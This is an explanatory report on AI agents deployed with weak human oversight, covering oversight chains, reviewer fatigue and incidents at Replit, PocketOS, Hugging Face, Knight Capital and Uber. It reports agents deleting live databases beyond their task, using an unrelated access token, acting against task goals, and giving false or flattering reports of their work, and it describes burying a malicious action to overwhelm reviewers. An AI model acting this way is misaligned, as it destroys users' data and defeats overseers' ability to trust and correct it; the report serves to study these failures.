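# Careless deployment of AI software: unread logs, over-trusted agents and failures of human oversight

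## What it means to watch an AI system at work

Careless deployment of AI software means giving an AI system access to code, data, mail or networks when nobody can notice and stop its mistakes. Sometimes records exist but nobody reads them. Sometimes an employee clicks "approve" too fast to understand the request, or sees a problem but has no power to stop it. Most of the recent concern is about AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database.

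The usual safeguard is human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does, and warns that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Its reliability depends largely on what the agent can access and when a person can see what it is doing.

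### The parts of an agent

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, sends the model its text, picks out any request to use a tool, carries out that request and returns the result. OpenAI's developer guide *Architecture* separates the harness from the environment, where the agent runs commands and handles files. The environment can be a remote machine or an employee's own laptop.

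Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems. An agent often uses the credentials of the person who started it. Anthropic says in its guide *How Claude Code works* that its coding agent can run any command the user could run. So an engineer whose laptop holds the key to a customer database may have given the agent access to it, perhaps without thinking about it.

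Permissions are rules about which actions the agent may take and which need a person's consent first. When an action needs consent, the agent's software shows an approval prompt, which the person must answer before the action goes ahead. Isolation is a separate control that uses a sandbox, or walled-off part of a computer, to limit what an action can affect once it runs. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* distinguishes between the two, and users would do well to do the same, because a sandbox may cover less than its name suggests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the sandbox in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex provides. External tools that a user connects have to enforce their own limits.

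A log is the stored record of what a system did and when. A transcript is the full record of one agent run, including its messages, tool calls and any visible reasoning. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, so a transcript normally exists, but somebody still has to open it. Monitoring means having people or software examine logs or live activity to notice trouble and respond. An alert is a message that monitoring software sends to a person when something looks wrong.

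### From request to changed file

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests", where tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. The harness sends the model this request along with standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the working folder. In Bolin's description of the loop, the model then outputs either a closing message or a request for a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the growing text and queries the model again, so one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

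Anthropic says the agent typically handles this request by running the tests, reading the errors, searching for the relevant files, reading and editing them, and running the tests again. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent needs consent for everything except reading, so the developer should see three prompts, one for the edit and one for each test run. In a mode that accepts edits automatically, only the two prompts for the test runs remain. In auto mode there would normally be none, because a second AI model reviews most of the agent's actions in the person's place and blocks those it rates as risky. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode.

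The developer could look at the plan before any work starts, at the prompts and the scrolling output during the run, or at the closing message, the changed file and the transcript afterwards. Each shows different things. For example, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command.

An agent's closing message is the easiest thing to read and the weakest evidence of what it did. If the agent deletes a failing test, it can truthfully report that all tests now pass. Only the changed file, or the prompt for that edit, would show the deletion. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber describes agents that take an action nobody intended and then report that the task went fine. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, he advises checking outcomes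 against a log that the agent cannot alter. The agent may be able to alter a transcript kept on the machine where it runs commands.

If the developer spots a problem, they can press the escape key to cancel the running action, and Claude Code can restore earlier versions of edited files. It cannot undo changes to remote databases or other outside systems.

### Deployment, carelessness and intent

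In this report, deployment means putting an AI system to work with real access, whether for customers, for staff or in a developer's own tests and research. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system, and the provider is the one that built it. The European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinction, although its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Its term "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use" (European Commission, *Article 3*). A company that runs its own model on its own work is both provider and deployer.

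It is open to dispute whether internal tests belong under this heading. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and they distinguish it from development, where the tools are not yet in operation. A trial of an unfinished model could count as either. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead uses the model's task as the criterion. It includes models that do work shaping the developer's research or infrastructure, and explicitly lists model evaluations as such work.

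The wider reading is better for studying harm, because an AI system needs access for its mistakes to do damage, and internal systems often have more of it. Kwon and Casper describe internal models that comply with any request, can write to experimental code and can launch training runs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began in internal cybersecurity evaluations under reduced safeguards.

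It helps to distinguish careless deployment from other sources of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, though the paper defines "knowingly" so broadly that a bias instilled by training can count. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will.

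This scheme leaves out carelessness because carelessness describes the deployer, who gave a system more access than the task needed or left nobody able to stop it. It can accompany any of the scheme's categories. If a customer talks an AI support agent into handing over other customers' records, that is misuse, but the company was also careless to give the agent the whole database.

Real cases are often hard to classify as mistakes or misalignment. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes code branches deleted after a misread instruction, an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a live database. The company attributes all of these to an overeager model taking initiative its user did not intend. Under the DeepMind definitions, the classification depends on what the model "knew", which a transcript will rarely establish. The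 question that bears on carelessness is whether the agent needed access to a live database, and that is much easier to answer.

An incident can have several causes at once, as Shah and colleagues expect. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reports that its models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. The models' behavior does not excuse those weaknesses. The DeepMind paper sets mistakes aside because standard safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe harm from them very unlikely. That may be right for harm on the scale of humanity, which is the paper's subject. The argument is weaker for a lost database or a leaked file, because it assumes practices that a careless deployer has skipped.

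### The oversight chain

Six things have to happen between an AI system's mistake and a person stopping it. Together they make up the oversight chain:

1. Software records the event.
2. An alert, a prompt or a colleague brings it to someone's notice.
3. That person reads the record.
4. The reader understands what it means.
5. The matter reaches someone with authority to act.
6. That person stops it in time.

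Suppose a coding agent starts restructuring a live customer database when it should have used a test copy. The log records the command, and monitoring software sends an alert. An engineer opens the alert and has to notice that the command names the live database. If the engineer cannot cut off the agent's access, someone who can must be told before the restructuring finishes. The time available to intervene depends on the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, so someone must stop the agent before it takes one of those actions.

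Keeping logs is only the first step in overseeing an AI system. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool sent an alert on June 27, about two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. On-call staff traced the suspicious activity to OpenAI's agents but decided that the evaluation need not stop. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, complained to ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs and still caught none of its agents' behaviour. That is a little unfair, because the monitoring tool did flag suspicious activity and the failure came after the alert.

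A chain of fairly reliable steps can still be unreliable as a whole. If each of six steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Making one step perfect raises this only to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To stop nine mistakes in ten, a deployer would need every step to work about 98.3% of the time.

The 90% is invented for illustration, and treating the steps as independent is a simplification, since their failures share causes. On a short-staffed night, the same tired engineer may miss the alert, skim the log and put off calling the manager. When failures coincide like this, the chain holds more than 53% of the time, even if each step still fails 10% of the time. Improving one step can also make another harder. A company that sets its monitoring to flag more events gives its staff more to read, and Partnership on AI warns that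 badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people it is meant to help. With six steps that each fail 10% of the time, the chain could hold anywhere from 40% of the time, if no two failures coincide, to 90%, if all six always do.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can oversee an AI system by approving each action, by watching the run and interrupting it if needed, or by reviewing the record afterwards. Writers on the subject usually call the approver a human "in the loop" and the watcher a human "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces this spatial metaphor with a causal test of what happens if the person does nothing. An action that needs approval doesn't happen, while an action that is only being watched goes ahead. Someone who reads the logs afterwards can change how the system behaves in future but cannot prevent anything already recorded.

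A person is a gate if they can act before the result takes effect, however long that takes. A colleague who must approve the agent's change before it is merged into the company's main code is still a gate, even if the agent finished hours earlier. The developer who started the job may be a gate for the edit, a switch for the rest of the run and a reviewer the next morning.

Each of the three positions strains the oversight chain at a different point. People notice an approval prompt because it appears in front of them, but they may not read or understand it. After many prompts they may approve by habit, which researchers call approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, makes approving even easier. Watchers have to notice the trouble themselves, and their vigilance fades. Reviewers have time to read and may understand more, but they often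 come too late to stop anything.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes too far in calling approval of each action in a long agent task "impossible by construction", since Claude Code's Manual mode asks about most actions that change something. It is closer to the truth to say that people will not put up with approving every action for long. In its announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic conceded that a developer who must approve every file write and command cannot start a large task and walk away, and that some developers switch the checks off.

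Whether approving counts as oversight is also disputed. Baum and Laux hold that oversight in the legal sense belongs to the corrective position and requires a person with the preparation and capacity to intervene effectively. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their view. Excluding approvers altogether seems too strict, because an approver who reads a request and refuses it has prevented something. But the exclusion seems right if it means only that the click itself is not oversight. Baum and Laux allow that the same person can hold both roles, though Mitchell and colleagues point out the difficulty for an agent's user, who has to judge the safety of every step while trying to get a job done.

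### The kinds of evidence

Theory, much of it from older research on automation, explains why we should expect people's attention to fail. Applying it to AI agents is an inference that needs its own support, and Mitchell and colleagues describe their paper as a position paper.

Case reports show where a particular chain broke in detail that no other source offers, but the organisation at fault often controls that detail. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which OpenAI could redact. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Six days is still a short time to investigate an incident that involved many agents over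 several days.

Incident counts are broader but include only what somebody noticed and chose to report, so the deployers who monitor their systems least may report the fewest incidents. Surveys depend on what respondents know about their own systems, and firms that sell security products have an interest in alarming answers.

Usage records capture what people did with real agents, including how often they approved actions or interrupted the agent. These records usually come from the provider, and a recorded click does not show whether the person read the prompt. Experiments can test this, because the researcher plants an error and sees who catches it. But participants know they are being studied, the task is usually short, and missing the error does no real damage.

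## Why people stop watching automated systems

Psychologists and sociologists studied people who supervise machines in industrial plants, aircraft cockpits and the US space programme long before AI agents existed. Four explanations of why supervision fails come from that research or build on it. Reliable machines give people little reason to look and little practice at stepping in. Teams get used to shortcuts that have not yet caused them harm. Organisations make supervisors responsible for systems they have little control over. A busy system can use up people's limited attention.

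These explanations lead to different remedies, some of which conflict, so a deployer needs to know which explanation applies. Two official investigations allow a partial test of the explanations. One concerned the broker Knight Capital in 2012, and the other a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in 2018.

### Reliable machines leave people out of practice

The best-known account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which discusses operators in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers may automate because they regard operators as unreliable, yet they leave operators every task the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

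Taking over from an automated system gets harder because skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions. After a long spell of monitoring, the same operator may overshoot, and then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own adjustment. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour early to pick this up, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than average even though they have had less practice.

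Drawing on vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm should monitor for rare faults, which leaves the question of who would notice if the alarm broke. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy out readings without taking them in. They can likewise approve an AI agent's requests without taking them in.

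Bainbridge also made the more basic objection that if a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, no person can check those decisions as they happen. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A developer whose coding agent writes code faster than they can read it is in much the same position.

In this research, complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, combines complacency and automation bias in one model based on attention. The experiments they reviewed showed that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Developers are in this situation when they start an agent and turn to other work, and being free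 to do other work is a large part of the reason for using an agent.

From an employee's point of view, it can even be sensible to stop checking. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in 1,000 actions, and checking an action takes two minutes. Finding that mistake takes about 33 hours. If the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, finding one takes about 333 hours, and few people would keep checking with the same care. But the mistake may still do as much damage as before, and the employee who saves the hours often doesn't bear the loss.

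If this explanation is right, people will check less as systems improve, and they will cope worst with rare faults. The problem will also grow as experienced staff leave. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields that depend on technology to identify where the ironies she described persisted.

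Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and suggest a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may push models towards confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then check carefully even less often.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. This distinction is fair, but I think Bainbridge's own argument gives a simpler answer, which is that adapting to a reliable machine leads people to check it less.

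The comparison with industrial plants has limits. An aircraft in flight needs someone to stabilise it, whereas a developer can usually stop a coding agent without much harm. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. Stopping an agent takes only a keypress, but the developer needs skill to judge when to do it. Her half-hour figure may not carry over either, because it applies to a display on which little happens. An agent's output scrolls continuously, and it is hard to monitor because very little of it matters.

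### How a shortcut becomes the standard

Bainbridge was mainly concerned with individual operators. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can stop taking a warning seriously. She called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that repeated departures from the rules become normal. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts that NASA officials repeatedly approved shuttle flights despite a known problem with rubber seals called O-rings. Challenger exploded 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died.

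Each safe outcome makes the next approval easier, but a run of safe outcomes is weaker evidence than it feels. If a shortcut causes serious harm once in every 500 uses, a team that uses it 100 times has an 82% chance of seeing no harm (0.998¹⁰⁰). Even a harm rate of 3% per use would leave about a 5% chance of 100 clean results. The team will naturally feel that it has tested the shortcut, but it has only ruled out higher rates of harm.

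People inside an organisation may also stop noticing what is odd about it. In *Normalization of deviance*, the programmer Dan Luu describes an otherwise excellent employer that lost perhaps half of its new hires in their first year, which the staff considered normal. A newcomer is often more likely than long-standing staff to notice that nobody reads the agent's logs.

In 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red. He uses the term for gradually coming to rely too much on the output of language models, above all in agents. He treats a language model as an unreliable component that designers should not trust. On that view, a team departs from good practice each time it lets output through unchecked, even if the output is fine.

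A developer might begin by approving every command an agent runs. After a week without problems, they let file edits through automatically, and after a month they let the agent run unattended on a test machine. Later they do the same on a laptop that has credentials for a live database. The agent now has unsupervised access to customer data, although the developer never decided to grant it.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) connects Rehberger's essay to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. Willison had long wondered whether anyone would care about this weakness before it caused real economic harm in a case that made headlines. If Vaughan's account is right, many organisations will not care until that happens.

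If this explanation is right, controls will loosen in small steps, and the records will show a series of similar exceptions before the harmful one. It could fit OpenAI's decision to let its evaluation continue after the alert that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion, but one decision cannot show a drift. An investigator would need to know whether staff had become more relaxed about alerts of the same kind over time.

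Normalisation of deviance is easy to overuse as an explanation. After a disaster, almost any shortcut that preceded it looks like deviance, and few people study the teams that took the same shortcut without harm. The idea also assumes that people drifted from a standard, but many deployers of AI never set one.

Some relaxation is justified. A team that has seen 10,000 harmless runs of a minor action can reasonably stop checking each one. That record becomes much weaker evidence once the provider replaces the model or the team gives the agent a new tool, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

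### The supervisor who takes the blame

Complacency and normalisation concern people who could have stopped the system if they had paid attention. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the supervisor had little real control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it.

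A company could create such a position without intending to. It wants the speed of automation, while a regulator, a customer or its own policy requires a human in charge. The easiest way to satisfy both is to have an employee approve the system's output without giving them the time or power to change it. If something goes wrong, the log will record the employee's approval. Bainbridge described the job as very boring but very responsible, with no opportunity to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility demands.

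In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn against arrangements in which people can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene. For example, an employee might approve an agent's requests all day but need a manager's consent to pause it. Even if the employee notices, reads and understands a problem, the oversight chain breaks at the fifth step because the problem has not reached someone with authority to act.

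Elish's idea explains who gets blamed after a failure, not why people stopped paying attention beforehand. It bears on attention indirectly, since people who cannot change an outcome have little reason to watch closely. An organisation that can blame an individual also has less reason to fix the system's design. Both points are plausible inferences. If they are right, an organisation will respond to an incident by disciplining or retraining the supervisor and will leave the system mostly unchanged.

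The term can also excuse too much, because some supervisors do have control and neglect to use it. The useful question in each case is whether an attentive person in the same position could have prevented the harm. Investigators answered that question in the Uber case.

### Attention as a limited supply

A person who oversees AI agents often has too much to look at, whereas Bainbridge's plant operator has too little. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation. Agents act faster and at greater scale than people can follow, and the volume grows with the number of agents. Reviewers then develop automation bias and approval fatigue, and over time they may disengage or lose the knowledge they need to review. Reid and colleagues point out that saturation can set in long before a failure reveals it.

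Having several agents also makes each decision harder to understand. The planning behind a decision may be spread across many agents' logs, so a reviewer could read one agent's entire log and still not know why the system acted as it did.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Emre Turan, an independent researcher, simulated the problem. He assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and, by hand, labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. He deliberately chose many hard cases. Some were disguised destructive commands. Others looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages that a developer can easily restore.

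In Turan's set-up, software called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

It is not obvious that "too risky" has a single correct meaning. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about compliance. He measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement we would expect from chance:

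κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Turan's reviewers reached 0.52, which researchers conventionally call moderate. For example, if chance alone would make two reviewers agree on 40% of the actions, a kappa of 0.52 would mean they agreed on about 71%, which is the 40% plus 52% of the remaining 60%. The reviewers disagreed mostly about how much risk to tolerate, with the pragmatic reviewer calling 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45.

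Turan makes clear that all three reviewers were the same kind of software playing different roles, so the 0.52 figure is at best a rough stand-in for disagreement between people. It still illustrates why a company cannot simply tell its staff to stop "risky" actions and expect consistent results.

The simulation also models the human reviewer as a formula. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

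Turan then varied how many actions the guard sent to this reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard sends the reviewer too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through itself, but if it sends too many, the reviewer tires and lets them through. The best setting lies between the two. When Turan scored the guard alone, ignoring the reviewer's fatigue, and weighted the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best-scoring policy was instead to send the reviewer almost everything.

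An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan compared two guards, with a reviewer capacity of 25. One guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. The more selective guard sent only 26%, and the attack kept failing until there were about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against both guards.

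This simpler example of the trade-off uses illustrative numbers and a formula that is not Turan's. An agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer who sees n actions a day catches each harmful one among them with probability 0.95·e^(−n/200), so attention declines smoothly as n grows.

Suppose a filter shows the reviewer 50 actions, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. The chance of catching each harmful action is 0.95·e^(−0.25), or about 74%, so the reviewer catches about 5.9. If the filter instead shows 500 actions, including all 10 harmful ones, the chance falls to 0.95·e^(−2.5), or about 8%, and the reviewer catches about 0.8. A reviewer who sees all 1,000 actions catches about 0.06, or roughly one harmful action every two weeks.

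The reviewer catches more harmful actions with the short list partly because its filter is good. If the company picked 50 actions at random, they would include an average of only 0.5 harmful actions, and the reviewer would catch about 0.4 a day. But the filter does not have to be excellent. If the list of 50 contained just two of the harmful actions, the reviewer would still catch about 1.5 a day, nearly twice as many as with the list of 500.

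The result also depends on how fast attention fades. If it faded ten times more slowly, with 2,000 in place of 200 in the formula, both lists would yield about 7.4 catches. If it faded more slowly still, the longer list would be better. A formula like this is not a sound basis for a review policy without measurements of the people who will do the reviewing.

Turan says that his own model's central result follows directly from its assumption that reviewers tire, and he proposes a study of real reviewers as the next step. The model also assumes that tired reviewers keep up their pace and get careless. Some people would slow down instead, and the company would face delays and a growing queue.

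The idle operator Bainbridge describes seems to need more to do, while a reviewer whose attention is overloaded seems to need fewer requests. Many approval prompts have been redesigned to reduce requests for that reason. But nearly everything that either person checks is fine. Deployers should therefore consider how often a check finds a real problem, as well as how many checks there are.

### Knight Capital, 2012

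Knight Capital was a large US stockbroker that used automated software to send its customers' orders to stock exchanges. The software contained no AI, which makes its failure easier to trace. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

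In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that routed its orders. A technician missed one of them, and no second technician checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the company had moved Power Peg's check for completed orders without retesting the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

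At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders to fill them long after they had been filled. In 45 minutes it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

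Knight's software recorded the problem almost an hour and a half before the damage began, but oversight failed at the next step. Other parts of it failed after 9:30. Senior staff noticed a huge position in one account, but that account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the account's $2 million limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and the router stayed connected to the markets while the technology team looked for the cause.

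These explanations only partly fit the Knight case. Limited attention might account for the unread emails if the staff received many similar messages every day, but a group of people could have read 97 emails. Normalisation fits the years in which Knight left a broken function on its servers, and perhaps the habit of ignoring such emails. It does not fit the faulty installation, because Knight had no written rule requiring a second check from which staff could have drifted. The technician who missed a server could have become a moral crumple zone, but the SEC directed its findings at the company.

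The simplest account is that Knight had not assigned anyone to read those emails. All four explanations concern people who are supposed to be watching, so they explain little about a company that never appointed anyone. An organisation that stores its agents' transcripts without deciding who will read them is in the same position.

Even an attentive reader would have had little time to act after the market opened. For very fast failures, Bainbridge advised installing a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the process at all. The SEC found that Knight lacked a control to compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, even a crude comparison could have triggered an automatic shutdown early on.

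### The Uber test-car death, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

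The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour. At that speed, a car covers more than 110 metres in that time. The software kept tracking her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent one, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften a crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking, and relied on the operator instead.

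The operator was looking down towards her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The finding supports Bainbridge's general point about watching a machine that usually works, but the details fit less well. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, well within Bainbridge's half-hour limit, and the operator had put the phone within view at the start of the trip. The competing task was also entertainment, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey had manual work in mind. Overload does not explain the crash, since she had only one car and one road to watch.

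Uber had made the operator's attention more important but had done little to help her stay attentive. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, it cut the number of safety drivers in each test car from two to one. A second person might have watched the road or told the driver to put her phone away. A camera inside the car recorded her glances, but it could not prevent the crash because people watched the recording only afterwards.

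The change to a single driver looks like a relaxed standard of the kind Vaughan described, but calling it normalisation would require evidence that uneventful test drives had persuaded Uber that one driver was enough. The company could have had other reasons, such as cost. The NTSB did trace three contributing causes to an inadequate safety culture at Uber: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency.

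It is less clear whether the operator was a moral crumple zone. The case for it is that Uber gave one person a tedious task at which people predictably fail, removed the car's safeguards, and then depended on her. The NTSB also listed her failure before the company's in its statement of probable cause. But it concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She had a clear duty to watch, and the steering wheel and brake pedal gave her more control than Elish's term implies. It seems fairest to hold both responsible, the operator for looking away and Uber for a design in which doing so could kill someone.

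Uber still changed the design after investigators had identified the operator's failure. It made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while the car drove itself, which the NTSB agreed reduced the risk. Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If the company's claim is right, the car would have avoided her without the operator's help.

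## Case reports from businesses, courts and public bodies

Government investigators examined what happened at Knight Capital and Uber, but public accounts of incidents involving AI agents usually come from the customer who lost the data or the company that sold the product. Both have reasons to describe events in their own favor. Their accounts are most credible where they agree, or where one of them admits something embarrassing.

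### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. Nine days and more than 100 hours into the work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

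According to SaaStr, the agent could reach live data because Replit apps then used a single database for both testing and real customers, which Lemkin's team had not realised. When some of the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands against that database.

Lemkin was supervising the agent more closely than many users would. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit's software did not enforce it, and SaaStr says the platform had no way to do so. The oversight chain broke at the second step, because no prompt or alert showed Lemkin the command before it ran.

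Oversight failed again after the deletion, when the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data and he believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Lemkin eventually recovered the data himself. He had read the agent's report, but it left him with a false understanding of the situation, which is a failure at the fourth step. He told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

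SaaStr calls the false claim a lie. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, attributed it to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents. SaaStr also lists this gap among the causes, so missing information seems at least as likely an explanation as deceit. Press reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but models produce such explanations when asked, and they are poor evidence of what caused the commands.

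The central facts are well supported, because Masad had strong reason to dispute them and did not. He wrote that the agent, while working in development, had deleted production data (data in live use), and that this should never be possible. Replit then promised to separate test and live databases automatically, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode would not enforce a code freeze.

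### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On April 24, 2026, the company was using Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test copy of the system. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

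The agent encountered mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. This required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to send Railway instructions. Railway's system required no confirmation, and within nine seconds the command had deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

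The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. Railway later restored the database, and the customer has all its data back, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who read only Crane's post would think the loss was permanent, although the deletion did harm business that Saturday.

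The two men also disagree about Railway's product. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, but concedes that the choice was not obvious to users creating a token and that the easiest path gave them one with more access than the work required. Crane also said the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster copies offsite and that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab's corrections are easier to believe because both still leave Railway with a badly designed product.

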